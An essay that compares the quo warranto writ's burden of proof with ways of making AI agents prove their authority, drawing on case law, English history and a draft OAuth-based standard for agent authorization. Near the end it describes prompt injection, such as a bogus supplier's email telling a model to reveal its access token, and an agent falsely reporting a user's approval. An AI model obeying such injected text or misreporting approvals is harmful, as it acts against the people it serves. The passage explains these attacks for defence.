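# Requiring AI agents to prove their mandate, on the model of the quo warranto writ

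## Burdens of proof and delegated authority

Quo warranto, Latin for "by what warrant?", is a legal procedure in which the holder of an office or privilege must prove the right to it, while the challenger need prove nothing. Ordinarily, whoever makes an accusation in court has to prove it. The same choice arises with AI agents, which are language models joined to software that lets them send messages, move files or spend money for someone. When it is unclear whether an agent had permission for something it did, either the person who objects must show that it did not, or somebody on the agent's side must show that it did.

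Suppose a furniture maker pays a contractor to answer email from shops, and the contractor gives the work to an AI agent. The agent sends a retail chain a confidential schedule of discounted prices. The furniture maker sues the contractor, saying it had cleared only the published catalogue for sending. The contractor replies that the maker's sales manager said by telephone to let the chain have whatever it needed to decide. The manager remembers the call differently, and nobody recorded it. If neither side can prove what the manager said, who loses?

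A court must treat a disputed fact as either having happened or not. Lord Hoffmann explained this in *In re B (Children)* (2008), a decision of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. He compared the law to a binary system whose only values are 0 and 1, in which "there is no room for a finding that it might have happened." If the judge remains in doubt, the party with the burden of proof loses on that fact, and the court treats it as not having happened.

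### The ordinary rule

The burden of proof can decide a case, as it did in the dispute behind the US Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005). Brian Schaffer had learning disabilities, and his parents thought a Maryland school district's plan for teaching him was inadequate. They wanted the district to pay for a private school. After a hearing, an administrative judge put the burden of proof on the parents and ruled for the district. A federal court then held that the burden lay on the district. The same administrative judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents.

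The Supreme Court put the burden back on the party seeking relief, in this case the parents. It said that decisions rarely place the whole burden of persuading the judge on the other side from the outset, calling such decisions "extremely rare". The usual justification, which *Michigan Rule of Evidence 301, I Presume* repeats, is that a plaintiff disturbs the existing order and ought to give grounds for doing so. Also, if a bare accusation were enough to make the other party prove its innocence, anyone could put others to great trouble and expense with almost no effort.

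As an exception, a defendant who relies on an excuse or exemption may have to prove it. The furniture maker's lawyers would therefore argue that permission is the contractor's excuse, while the contractor's lawyers would argue that the absence of permission is part of the furniture maker's claim. The textbook *Understanding Evidence* (*§ 4.02 Allocation of Burdens*, 2018) lists policy, possession of the evidence and probabilities as the considerations that guide who bears the burden. Possession of the evidence helps the furniture maker most, because the contractor runs the AI agent and holds its settings, instructions and records.

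The Schaffers made much the same argument about their school district. The Court considered it their most plausible argument but rejected it because the statute already let parents inspect their child's records and obtain an independent evaluation. A challenger who can obtain the evidence has less need for the burden of proof to be reversed, and the same would be true of a furniture maker whose contract let it inspect the agent's records.

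The effect of the ordinary rule also depends on who sues whom. Suppose the retail chain orders at the discounted prices and insists that the furniture maker honour them. The chain is now relying on the permission, so the chain must prove it. In *Phoenix Western Holding Corporation v. Gleeson* (1972), the trial judge had expected a company to prove that its supposed agent lacked authority to bind it. An Arizona appeal court held that those who relied on the authority had to prove it.

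If the telephone call remains unproved, the furniture maker could lose to the contractor because it cannot show that permission was missing, and still defeat the chain because the chain cannot show that permission existed. One court would treat the email as permitted and another would treat the same email as unpermitted, though neither had found out what the manager said.

### Production and persuasion

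The phrase "burden of proof" covers two separate duties. The burden of production is the duty to bring some evidence on a point. *Section 6 Persuasion and Production* explains from Missouri case law that a party meets this burden by bringing enough evidence for a judge or jury to weigh. A party that brings less loses on that point as a matter of law. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the judge, so the party who bears it loses if doubt remains. Prakken and Sartor observe that common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, distinguish the two duties explicitly, while civil-law systems usually leave the distinction implicit.

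The duties need not fall on the same party. *Understanding Evidence* (*§ 4.05 Key Points*) gives the example of self-defence. In some American jurisdictions, the accused must bring some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then persuade the jury that the accused did not act in self-defence.

In the dispute over the price schedule, the parties disagree about whether the furniture maker had permitted the email. There are four ways to assign the two burdens, and they give different results depending on whether the judge has no evidence or has evidence from both sides and cannot decide.

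| Who must produce evidence | Who must persuade | Neither side brings evidence | Both sides bring evidence and doubt remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture maker | Furniture maker | Furniture maker loses | Furniture maker loses |
| Contractor | Furniture maker | Contractor loses | Furniture maker loses |
| Furniture maker | Contractor | Furniture maker loses | Contractor loses |
| Contractor | Contractor | Contractor loses | Contractor loses |

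If only the burden of production moves to the contractor, it must produce some evidence, such as a copy of the instructions it gave the AI agent or a statement from the employee who took the call. The furniture maker must then still convince the judge, and loses if it cannot. If the burden of persuasion also moves, the contractor loses whenever doubt remains, however much evidence it has produced. Quo warranto puts both burdens on the holder of the office.

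The US Supreme Court remarked in *Schaffer* that the evidence would be evenly balanced in very few cases, but it was referring to hearings with witnesses, lawyers and school records. A judge has much less to weigh when the evidence is one unrecorded telephone call, so the burden of proof is more likely to decide the case.

### Agent, principal and mandate

A language model by itself turns text into text. According to *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), developers make it into an AI agent by adding a way of breaking a large task into smaller ones, a memory outside the model, and connections to other programs that let it search the web, read a company's files or make a payment. In the furniture maker's correspondence, the agent probably read the chain's message, identified a question about bulk prices, searched the shared folder, found the schedule, and called the mail program with the file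 attached. No person looked at the email before the agent sent it.

The principal is the person or organization for whom an agent acts, in this case the furniture maker. The term comes from agency law, where the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), which sets out the American rules, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act for another and under the other's control. Software makes no such agreement, and Kleinberger (2011) states in a textbook that a computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as a go-between. Lawyers could well treat the contractor as the furniture maker's agent, but they would treat the AI agent as equipment. Here, "human agent" means a person who is an agent under agency law.

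An agent's mandate is what the principal has authorized it to do and the limits on that authority. Principals rarely spell out those limits. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform with a $100,000 investment. The user doesn't specify which platform the agent may use, what kinds of transactions it may enter or which customers it may approach.

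Human agents face the same difficulty, and the law deals with it through implied authority, which allows an agent to do what they reasonably understand the task to require. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a document that must go by overnight mail, arrive by 10 a.m. and cost no more than $100 to send. If one carrier charges $95 and another charges $75 but has been less reliable lately, an agent who chooses the $95 carrier has probably stayed within the mandate, while one who spends $150 has exceeded it.

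The instruction "whatever it needs to decide", if the sales manager gave it, is loose in this way, and a judge would have to determine whether it covered confidential prices. A human agent's actual authority under the Restatement depends on what the agent reasonably believed the principal wanted, based on the principal's words and conduct. This test is awkward to apply to an AI agent because there is no settled way to establish what it believes; Kolt calls recovering such "knowledge" an open scientific question. A judge could still apply the objective part of the test and ask what a reasonable reader would have taken the principal's words to permit.

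The retail chain might have a claim even if the email fell outside the mandate. Under the rule of apparent authority, an outsider may hold a principal to an act the principal never authorized if the outsider reasonably believed it was authorized and that belief traces back to something the principal did. An email address under the furniture maker's name might be enough. The rule protects outsiders without widening the mandate, so the furniture maker could still complain to the contractor.

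An AI agent that can delete a file does not thereby have permission to delete it, just as an archivist with a key to the stacks may not burn the files. The contractor's remaining argument fails for this reason, because it infers from the agent's access to the price folder and the mail program that the agent was permitted to use them as it did. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel's point that the purposes for which a person may use a delegated power are narrower than those for which the person could use it. The Restatement requires human agents to act only within their actual authority and, separately, not to pass on the principal's confidential information for their own ends or a third party's. Both duties would be redundant if the power to do something implied permission to do it. The furniture maker's agent could do far more than it was permitted to do, since the connection that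 let it send the catalogue let it send the price schedule just as easily.

### Four questions

To be complete, a rule requiring AI agents to prove their mandate must settle four things that quo warranto settles for officeholders, and the comparison between the two depends on these four things.

- **Who may demand proof?** The furniture maker has an obvious interest, since the prices were its own. The chain, a regulator or the company that runs the mail service might want to ask as well.
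- **What counts as proof?** The contractor could offer its employee's recollection, the agent's own log, a written instruction, or a permission that a separate computer system had recorded beforehand.
- **Who judges it?** A court might do so a year later. A program that checks each email before it leaves might do so in a fraction of a second, with far less understanding of what the manager meant.
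- **What follows when proof is missing?** The mail program could refuse to send the message, the furniture maker could cut off the agent's access, or a court could make someone pay.

An AI agent least resembles the holder of an office in the consequences it can face. A person who cannot show a right to an office can lose it, but an AI agent has no office or property to lose. In the overnight-mail example, the human agent who spent $150 against a limit of $100 would owe the principal the extra $50. Riedl and Desai point out that software agents face no such penalties. Withdrawing an AI agent's access may prevent another email, but the people who were using the agent bear the inconvenience and the cost.

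The burden therefore falls in practice on whoever deploys the agent. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the CMA, Britain's competition and consumer regulator, tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. Fines for breaching consumer law can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

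The comparison with an employee has a limit in private lawsuits, however. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, is a legal statement drafted for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology. According to SCL's summary, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), an AI system has no legal personality and cannot owe duties, so nobody can be vicariously liable for what it does in the way an employer is for an employee's wrong. A claimant has to find a duty that the deployer itself owed, usually under a contract or in negligence. The furniture maker would sue the contractor for breaching their agreement or for carelessly connecting the agent to the price folder.

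If the furniture maker had run the AI agent itself, it would have been both principal and deployer. If the retail chain had then demanded proof, the firm would have had to prove its own instructions, and it could have supplied or denied a permission after the event, whichever suited it. Proof of a mandate is worth little in that situation unless it dates from before the email.

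## How quo warranto makes the holder prove the right

English lords in the thirteenth century held franchises, which were privileges that belonged to the Crown unless it had granted them away, such as the right to hold a court and keep its profits. Some lords had a royal charter for their franchise, but many had no record of a grant and could say only that their families had exercised the privilege for as long as anyone remembered.

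### Edward I's inquiries

From 1218 the king's travelling justices used the writ of quo warranto to ask lords how they had acquired their franchises. Edward I turned these questions into a general inquiry, announcing in the Statute of Gloucester of 1278 that he meant to find out what was his and what belonged to others. Until 1294 his justices travelled the kingdom asking lords by what warrant they held their courts and other liberties.

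Some justices demanded a charter, while others accepted long use, so whether a lord without documents kept his court could depend on which justice heard his case. A strict demand for charters would also have destroyed genuine rights, because many of the original grants had never been recorded. Lapsley (1927), in *John de Warenne and the quo waranto Proceedings in 1279*, described the king's theory of sovereignty as sound law and the barons' claims from long use as, in a good many cases, sound history.

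The best-known story about the inquiries is doubtful. A chronicler wrote that Earl John de Warenne came before the justices in 1279, held out a rusty sword as his warrant and made a defiant speech, and that other magnates took his side and left in uproar. Lapsley pointed out that these magnates seem to have accepted the court's authority and pleaded their cases, as Warenne himself did. The story appeared in eight editions of *Stubbs' Charters*, a standard collection of documents, until the historian J. H. Round rejected it in 1910 and the next editor left it out.

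Resistance from the lords and the lack of records eventually forced Edward to compromise. *The Statute of Quo Warranto*, which he issued in 1290, gives a more modest reason for the change: cases had stalled because the justices did not know what he wanted. The statute let a lord keep a liberty if he and his predecessors had used it since before the reign of Richard I, or throughout that reign, and had continued using it without interruption or misuse. Richard came to the throne in 1189, so the lord had to account for about a hundred years of use.

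No witness could remember that far back, so the statute let the lord prove his case by an inquest, in which local people decided the facts, or by other sufficient means. The justices then adjourned the case and gave the lord a sealed record to take to the king, who confirmed the right in writing. If the lord had a charter, the justices judged his claim by its terms. A lord who could prove neither a charter nor long use had to rely on the common law. Edward also promised a remedy to those who had lost their franchises since Easter, and moved the cases to the lords' own counties to spare them expense.

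The compromise still required the lord to prove his right, but it let him use more kinds of proof. It also gave him a document at the end, so his heirs would not have to rely on their neighbours' knowledge.

A business that deploys an AI agent has a weaker claim to the same leniency. The furniture maker's contractor could have written down its instructions on the day it switched the agent on, whereas a lord in 1290 could not record a grant that a long-dead king had made to his ancestor. If the contractor had answered shops' emails for months without complaint, a court might still treat that as some evidence of what the maker allowed.

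### Disclaim or justify

The original writ was slow, and a judgment on it bound even the Crown, according to *Quo Warranto in Missouri*, a 1972 note in the *Washington University Law Quarterly*. Royal lawyers replaced it with the "information in the nature of a quo warranto". An information is an accusation that a law officer files without going through a grand jury. The procedure was criminal at first, gradually became civil, and passed to the American states. England has since abolished it and relies on injunctions instead, but Americans still use it and call it quo warranto.

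Two Illinois appeals from the early twentieth century set out how the procedure works when the state challenges someone's right to a public office:

1. The state's lawyer files an information alleging that a named person holds the office without lawful authority. The accusation can be in general terms.
2. The holder must disclaim or justify. To disclaim is to give up any claim to the office, and to justify is to assert a right to it. A simple denial of the accusation is not enough.
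3. A holder who justifies must set out the full title, meaning every fact needed to give a legal right to the office. For an elected post these would include a lawful election, a winning vote and the qualifications that the law requires.
4. If the state disputes those facts, the holder must prove them. If the holder fails, the court gives judgment of ouster, which removes the holder from the office.

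In the earlier appeal, the State's Attorney of Cook County had challenged three trustees of the village of Franklin Park. The trustees filed a plea of justification, which the state disputed. They then asked for postponements, tried to have the case dismissed and offered no evidence, so the trial court ousted them. Presiding Justice Baker (1913), in *People ex rel. Hoyne v. Hennessey*, upheld the judgment. He explained that a quo warranto information only calls on the defendants to show their warrant and does not allege a fact for the state to prove. The three trustees had shown no warrant.

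The other appeal was harder because the state had specifically alleged that David Andrews, the supervisor of Kickapoo township, was an alien born in Britain and so could not hold the office. Andrews replied that his father had come to America about sixty-seven years earlier and had become a citizen while Andrews was under twenty-one, which made Andrews a citizen too. The father had died in about 1867, and both sides agreed that no court in the county had a record of his naturalization. The state brought some evidence that Andrews was born in England, though not enough to prove him ineligible, and Andrews brought no evidence.

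The trial judge followed the ordinary rule and decided for Andrews. Justice Carnes (1916) reversed the decision in *People ex rel. Kingsley v. Andrews*, writing that "The People are not bound to show anything." The state had chosen to say why it thought Andrews ineligible, but it did not have to prove the reason it gave.

Andrews had relied on Illinois election contests, in which a person who calls an officeholder an alien has to prove it. Carnes replied that the rule did not apply in quo warranto. Andrews would therefore have kept his office in an election contest but could lose it in quo warranto on the same evidence.

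Carnes sent the case back without deciding how much proof Andrews would have needed. He remarked that nothing in the record showed Andrews or his father exercising the rights of a citizen and voter. Such evidence might have helped Andrews the way long use helped a lord in 1290.

### What a certificate proves

An officeholder usually answers the challenge with a document, such as a certificate of election or a governor's commission. In *Littlefield v. Newell*, a dispute over the mayor of Lewiston, Judge Haskell held that a certificate in proper form from the proper authority shows title prima facie, meaning that it stands until the challenger brings evidence against it.

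The mayor's certificates showed that he would have lost without the votes of ward five. His challenger offered to prove that officials there had fraudulently reported more votes for the mayor than voters had cast. The trial judge asked whether the challenger could identify enough illegal votes to overturn the majority, or prove how many legal votes there had been. The challenger could do neither, so the judge dismissed the case.

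Haskell ruled that the judge had confused a challenge based on illegal votes with one based on a falsified return. Suppose, with invented figures, that a mayor trails by 150 votes in the rest of the city but wins ward five by 250, for an overall majority of 100. If the ward's return is honest but includes 60 illegal votes for the mayor, he still wins by 40, so a challenger who relies on illegal votes must find enough of them to change the result. If officials falsified the return, however, it is no evidence of how the ward voted, and the mayor is 150 votes behind unless he can prove the ward's votes by other evidence.

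The mayor had the burden of persuading the court throughout the case. His certificate met that burden provisionally, so the challenger had to produce evidence against it. If the challenger had proved fraud, the mayor would have been in the same position as a man with no certificate, and the challenger would not have had to prove who really won.

A genuine certificate can also fail as proof because it records a fact that is not in dispute. In *Commonwealth Ex Rel. Kelley v. Keiser* (1940), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that neither a governor's commission nor a certificate of election meets the burden when the challenge concerns a personal qualification. Election officials certify who received the most votes, not whether the winner is a citizen or lives in the district. A certificate of election would have done little to help Andrews in Illinois, since nobody was disputing the count.

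If the contractor produced a written instruction for its AI agent, the furniture maker could make either kind of attack. It might argue that someone wrote the instruction after the email went out, or it might accept the document as genuine and argue that permission to send "product information" did not cover confidential prices.

### Private challengers and leave to sue

The state brought both Illinois cases, but private challengers often have to prove more. In *State Ex Rel. Clark v. Klingensmith* (1935), before the Supreme Court of Florida, a Republican candidate for county commissioner had lost by 1,209 votes to 1,204. He disputed 22 ballots, among them eight absentee votes and three that he said officials had wrongly left out of his total. The Attorney General refused to bring the case, so the candidate sued in his own name.

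A Florida statute allowed such a suit but required the challenger to prove his own title in full. The court concluded that he could not rely on the weakness of his opponent's case and had to show both that the Democrat had not won and that he himself had. His burden of proof was therefore the same as in an ordinary election contest. Other courts have not always put the burden on a private challenger. In *Littlefield v. Newell*, the mayor still bore it even though a relator, the private person behind a quo warranto case, was pressing the challenge.

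The difference makes sense if the right to demand proof from the holder belongs to whoever granted the power. A public office comes from the state, so the state may ask its holder to account for it. A defeated candidate granted nothing and wants the office for himself. In the furniture maker's dispute, the maker is in the state's position, since any permission had to come from it. The retail chain, which wants to enforce the discounted prices, is closer to the Florida candidate.

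Many states also restrict who may start a case. In Missouri, a private relator needs a government lawyer's approval and a special interest in the matter, according to *Quo Warranto in Missouri*. A rival claimant to the office has such an interest, but an ordinary taxpayer does not. Courts have defended the restriction as a protection against harassment, though the note suggests that careful screening by the government lawyer could provide the same protection.

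California uses that kind of screening. A private person needs the Attorney General's permission, called leave to sue, partly to spare officials from answering frivolous challenges, according to *Quo Warranto* by the California Attorney General's Office. The applicant must submit a sworn complaint, a sworn statement of facts, and legal arguments, and the official has at least fifteen days to respond. Challengers in California therefore have to do a good deal of work before they can demand proof in court, though the demand itself may take little work. Even after giving leave, the Attorney General can take over the case or drop it.

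A dispute in the city of Avenal shows how the system works. In April 2026, more than three-quarters of voters chose to recall the mayor and three other council members. The four stayed in office and kept approving city spending. They argued that the recall was invalid because the council had never passed a resolution asking the county to run it. A judge had already refused to stop the vote on that ground, finding that the city had cooperated with the county for about six months.

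Residents applied for leave to sue on June 11, and the county later joined them. The Attorney General granted leave six days after the first application, in *Opinion No. 26-601* (Bonta and Welindt, 2026). The Attorney General considered whether quo warranto was the right remedy, whether there was a substantial question for a court, and whether a lawsuit would serve the public interest, but did not decide whether the four officials were entitled to their seats. The officials had objected that their removal would leave the council without a quorum, and the Attorney General left that problem for the court to consider when choosing a remedy.

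On August 24 a judge ruled that the four recalled Avenal council members were not lawfully in office. According to the Washington Examiner's *California judge rules Avenal officials who refused to leave after recall*, she found that their seats had been vacant since the county certified the recall in late May. ABC30's *Recalled Avenal city councilmembers cannot continue to hold office, judge rules* (2026) reported that voters would choose replacements in November. All four had won earlier elections, but proving that could not show they still had a right to their seats after the recall.

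Leave to sue does not seem hard to obtain once an application reaches a published decision. The California Attorney General's Office lists six successful quo warranto applications and one unsuccessful one in *Opinions published in 2026* (2026), which runs to early November. The list does not show how many people never applied because of the paperwork or the need for a lawyer. The wait can also be long. The unsuccessful application has a 2024 file number, and the decision came in February 2026.

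### Title and misconduct

In California, quo warranto tests whether someone has a right to hold an office, not how well they perform in it. The state Attorney General's Office gives as examples an official who may live outside the district and one who holds two incompatible offices. An official who takes bribes may be prosecuted or removed, but through another procedure. In Missouri, an official's conduct can also affect their right to the office, because courts there treat wilful misconduct by a public official as forfeiting it.

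California's division fits AI agents awkwardly. The furniture maker agrees that the contractor's agent was entitled to answer emails from shops but complains that one email went too far, which sounds more like misconduct in office than lack of title. If quo warranto dealt only with the right to hold a position, it would be a poor model for checking an agent's individual actions.

The older law of franchises offers a closer parallel. A borough that did more than its charter allowed was abusing its franchise, and the Crown could use quo warranto against it even though the charter was valid. Missouri courts have used a similar remedy, partial ouster, which takes away a usurped power and leaves the rest. *Quo Warranto in Missouri* describes a debt-collection company that had begun practising law without permission. The court ordered it to stop but let it keep its charter and continue collecting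 debts. In another case, the court barred state unemployment officials from putting their central office outside Jefferson City but left them in their posts.

Partial ouster is the form of quo warranto most like a limit on what an AI agent may do. A court or a computer system could require proof that the contractor's agent had authority to send the price schedule, without requiring proof that it could send the catalogue. The resemblance is incomplete because the Missouri cases concerned continuing practices, which an order could stop, and the agent sent the schedule only once.

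Quo warranto removes people from positions they still occupy. In July 2025 the United States used it against three directors of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which distributed federal money to public radio and television stations. President Trump had purported to dismiss them in April, but they continued to attend meetings and vote. The complaint, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Laura G. Ross* (2025), asked the court to oust them. The government argued at length that the president had the power to dismiss them, rather than only demanding that they prove their right to office.

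The court never decided the point. The government dropped its claims against two of the directors within about two weeks, after one had resigned and the other had sent a letter. The third later resigned, and both sides agreed that this left nothing to decide. The judge dismissed the case in January 2026, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Ross*, without ruling on the government's requests for the return of the directors' salaries and for an order setting aside what they had done since April.

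Leaving office can also protect decisions that depended on the person who left. The California Attorney General's Office's *Opinion Unit Monthly Report* (2026) records an application to remove a council member in Poway on the ground that his appointment was invalid. According to Ezel's summary, *CA Opinion No. 25-301 2025-12-04*, the appointment had depended on the vote of a colleague who had moved out of the city and since left the council. The Attorney General refused permission to sue, because a challenger could contest the colleague's right to his seat while he held it, but not afterwards to undo his vote.

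An AI agent may finish its work in seconds, long before anyone could bring a quo warranto case. To have the effect that quo warranto has on a sitting official, a demand for the agent's warrant would have to come before the agent acts.

### Misuse of the power to demand proof

Someone who can make others prove their rights can also choose whom to challenge. The editorial notes to *The Statute of Quo Warranto* criticize Edward I for challenging all the lords' privileges at once before judges he had appointed, which let him ruin his opponents and confirm the privileges of the rest. Historians have also read the inquiries more kindly, as an effort to define franchises, but the charter cases of the 1680s are harder to defend.

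Charles II's lawyers brought quo warranto against the City of London, accusing it of levying unlawful market tolls and publishing a petition that criticized the king. The City had charters, but they were not a complete answer. *Quo Warranto and the Borough Office Holder, 1700–1792* (Capper, McCormick and Dawson, 2025) explains that lawyers held that every franchise came with a condition against abusing it. In 1683 the Court of King's Bench declared that London had forfeited its charter and franchises to the Crown.

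The Crown also replaced the charters of about forty boroughs that elected members of Parliament. In many boroughs only a small group of officeholders could vote, so a new charter could change who chose the members. James II resumed the policy in 1688 and issued some thirty-five new charters after quo warranto had led boroughs to surrender their old ones. A borough that surrendered its charter never had its title tested in court.

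William of Orange, who displaced James later that year, said he had come to secure a free and lawful Parliament, and the Bill of Rights accused James of violating the freedom of elections. Parliament then reversed the judgment against London, which restored the City's charter but left the procedure in place. A company that runs an online service would face a temptation like Charles's if it could demand proof of their mandate from AI agents that competed with its own.

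In the next century, political parties used the procedure against individual mayors, aldermen and burgesses. An Act of 1711 allowed any person to start a case through an official of the court, without depending on the government. The Act was meant to offer an alternative to Parliament's election committee, which usually favoured the majority party. But parliamentary candidates concealed their involvement by using attorneys who lent their names to the cases, and Robert Walpole's government secretly paid for some of them. Chief Justice Mansfield once asked such a prosecutor, "who are you? What concern have you with the corporation?"

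The challengers usually won. Capper and colleagues report that more than 95% of the officers prosecuted in the year before the 1761 election either disclaimed or lost their offices. The figure was over 80% before the 1768 election and 60% before the 1774 election. Officers often gave up to avoid the expense, so these figures do not show that so many titles were bad. A losing officer could owe £50 to £200 for the other side's costs, plus a fine that was usually £80 to £200. All twenty-four Ipswich freemen prosecuted in 1773 conceded without contesting the case.

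Even a careful officer could lose his post because of an old mistake. In 1740 a candidate's agent in Weymouth found an argument in a law book that could disqualify hundreds of hostile voters. The town's aldermen had been nominating its mayors since 1616, although the charter gave that right to the common burgesses. By this argument, none of the 125 mayors since then had held a valid title, and neither had anyone they had sworn into office. The House of Lords agreed and ousted the mayor, who had followed a practice that nobody had questioned for more than a century. Walpole's allies were secretly managing the case against him.

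Parliament and the courts argued for decades over how long an officer's right to hold office could be challenged. In 1743 Lord Cholmondeley objected that a fixed limit would be like letting a thief keep stolen goods because the owner was slow to claim them. Lord Mansfield settled on twenty years in 1767, and his successor, Lord Kenyon, cut the period to six in 1791. Charles James Fox feared that the government could still disqualify its opponents at any time, because such limits did not ordinarily bind the Crown. The Act of 1792, which followed his bill, applied the six-year limit to the Crown as well.

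## How an AI agent shows its mandate before acting

In the eighteenth century, Parliament and the courts argued about how many years after an officer took up his post a challenger could still question his title. A computer can instead require a program to show permission before it opens a file or places an order, and refuse the request if the program cannot.

### Refusal by default

Computer designers had this rule long before there were AI agents. In 1965 Edward Glaser suggested basing access decisions on permission, so that a program may open a file only if a rule allows it. The alternative, exclusion, lets a program open any file unless a rule forbids it.

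People make mistakes in writing both kinds of rule, but they are more likely to discover a name missing from a list of who is allowed than from a list of who is forbidden. If a clerk leaves someone off the list of people who may read the payroll, that person complains the same morning and the clerk adds the name. If the clerk leaves someone off a list of people who may not read it, that person can read everyone's salary and has no reason to report the mistake.

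A companion rule is that the computer should check every request. Checking once and storing the answer is faster, but the computer must then update the stored answer whenever someone's authority changes. Together the two rules treat a requesting program much as quo warranto treats an officeholder. The computer refuses the request unless the program shows a permission that the computer can interpret.

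In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) apply these rules to each tool call, which they define as any request from a model that makes an outside system read, write, send or otherwise act on information. The furniture maker's email and the earlier search of the shared folder were both tool calls. They argue that a valid credential is not enough and that a system should decide each time whether the action falls within what this particular person delegated.

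Agents have access to too many tools for anyone to list everything they must not do. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public collections for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) consider a complete list of permitted actions infeasible too. They recommend limiting the resources an agent can reach, for example by letting it edit proposals but not budgets.

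### From a task to an access token

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes how an AI agent could get permission and show it. Engineers from OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business, Okta and three other companies wrote it as a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. By September 2026 an IETF working group had adopted the draft and replaced it with a version under the group's name. The rules described here come from the July text.

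The draft mostly reuses OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets people give one online service limited access to their account on another without sharing their password. Anyone who has allowed an app to read their calendar has probably used it.

Suppose the furniture maker sets up a second AI agent to buy supplies through an online purchasing service. The workshop manager tells it to keep the workshop in hinges, varnish and sandpaper this month, to spend no more than $1,000, and to use the two usual suppliers. Under the draft, an order would go through six steps:

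1. The manager gives the agent its task in ordinary language.
2. The agent works out what access it needs and asks an authorization server for it. This server issues permissions and is separate from the agent. The agent asks to place orders with two named suppliers, up to $1,000 in total.
3. The authorization server opens a page in the manager's browser. The manager logs in, preferably by a method that a fake website cannot capture, and approves or declines the request.
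4. If the manager approves, the server records the permission, called a grant, and sends the agent a code. The agent proves its own identity and exchanges the code for an access token. This credential names the agent, the manager, the service that may accept it, and the scope of the grant, meaning the actions and resources it covers.
5. The agent sends an order to the purchasing service with the token attached. The service checks that the token is genuine and in date, and compares its contents with the order.
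6. The service places the order if everything matches, and refuses it if anything does not.

The agent never learns the manager's password and has its own identity, so the purchasing service can tell the agent's orders from the manager's. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) adapts the draft for companies that host many agents for each customer. Each agent gets an identifier that the company never gives to another agent. The agent that answers the furniture maker's emails therefore could not pose as the one that buys hinges, even if the same contractor ran both.

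A plain OAuth scope might contain only "place orders". The purchasing service can enforce the $1,000 limit and the list of sellers only if the token includes them, which OAuth allows, or if the service keeps its own copy of the rule. Suppose the token includes them, and the agent submits three orders in the same month.

| Order | Approved seller? | Month's total if accepted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
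| Hinges for $640 from the first supplier | Yes | $640 | Service places the order |
| Varnish for $420 from the second supplier | Yes | $1,060 | Service refuses, because the total would exceed $1,000 |
| Sandpaper for $90 from a new online shop | No | $730 | Service refuses, because the seller is not on the list |

The agent lacked permission for those orders, which was reason enough for the service to refuse them. Nobody had to show that the workshop did not need the varnish or that the new shop was dishonest, just as Illinois did not have to prove that the supervisor of Kickapoo township was an alien. The service also did not check whether the first order was sensible, and would have bought the hinges even if the workshop already had plenty.

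The second step is the least certain. Kasselman and colleagues expect the agent to translate its task into a request for access, but their draft does not cover how. The manager said "the two usual suppliers", and the agent had to find out which two. If it chose the wrong ones, the manager could catch the mistake on the approval page. Every later check used the sellers and the sum on that page rather than the manager's original sentence.

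This would have changed the dispute over the price schedule. Nothing the sales manager said on the telephone would have counted as permission until someone turned it into a request and the manager approved it. The judge would then have had a dated record from before the email, naming particular documents, instead of two people's memories of a call.

### Why a click in the agent's own window is not enough

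Many agents ask for confirmation before doing something important. The buying agent might ask the workshop manager, in its own window, to confirm the $420 varnish order, and the manager might click "yes". Kasselman and colleagues do not accept this click alone as authorization. The agent has to take the confirmation to the authorization server, which can contact the manager separately, for instance by phone notification, and then decides whether to issue a new grant.

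The purchasing service receives only a message from the agent's software reporting that the manager clicked, and whether that software has permission is what is in question. A faulty agent could report a click that never happened, or show the manager one sum and send the service another. The mayor of Lewiston's certificates counted in court because they came from the proper authority, and they would have added nothing to his own word if he had written them himself.

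The OAuth method behind the phone notification is designed for exchanges that the agent's software starts, so it fits poorly when the need for confirmation arises mid-task. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and expect that someone will have to design a better method.

The draft also requires that the language model have no access to credentials. The software around the model, often called a harness, may keep the access token. To buy hinges, the model produces the details of the order, and the harness attaches the token when it sends the order.

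Keeping an agent's access token hidden from its model prevents the model from giving it away. The model reads text from strangers, and in an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email or a web page in the hope that the model will follow them. For example, a message from a bogus supplier might tell the model to reply with its access token.

For a similar reason, Kasselman and colleagues object to the fixed keys that many programs use to reach other services. Such a key usually lasts a long time and works for anyone who copies it. They prefer credentials that expire quickly and depend on a secret stored with the agent's software, so a copied credential is useless without the secret.

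Keeping the token from the model does not stop every prompt injection. A hidden instruction could still lead the model to order another $360 worth of hinges from the first supplier, and the harness would attach the token as usual. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a way around authorization, in which a stranger's text is acted on with the user's authority. The terms of the grant then limit the harm. In this example, the attacker could waste what was left of the $1,000 but could not send any of it to a seller who was not on the list.

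### Looking up a permission or carrying the proof

The purchasing service checks a token in one of two ways, depending on its kind. One kind is a string of characters that the service can't interpret, so it sends the token to the authorization server, which reports whether it is still valid and what it covers. OAuth calls this introspection. The other kind contains the details of the permission and the authorization server's digital signature, so the service can check it without contacting that server.

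A manager can cancel a looked-up token at once, because the next check will fail. But the authorization server must be available for every check, and each check discloses the order to it. A signed token works without the server but can still appear valid after the manager has cancelled it. Kasselman and colleagues reduce this risk by making tokens expire quickly and requiring services to stop accepting a token as soon as they are notified that it is no longer valid. They prefer looked-up tokens where a signed one would reveal personal details to the service.

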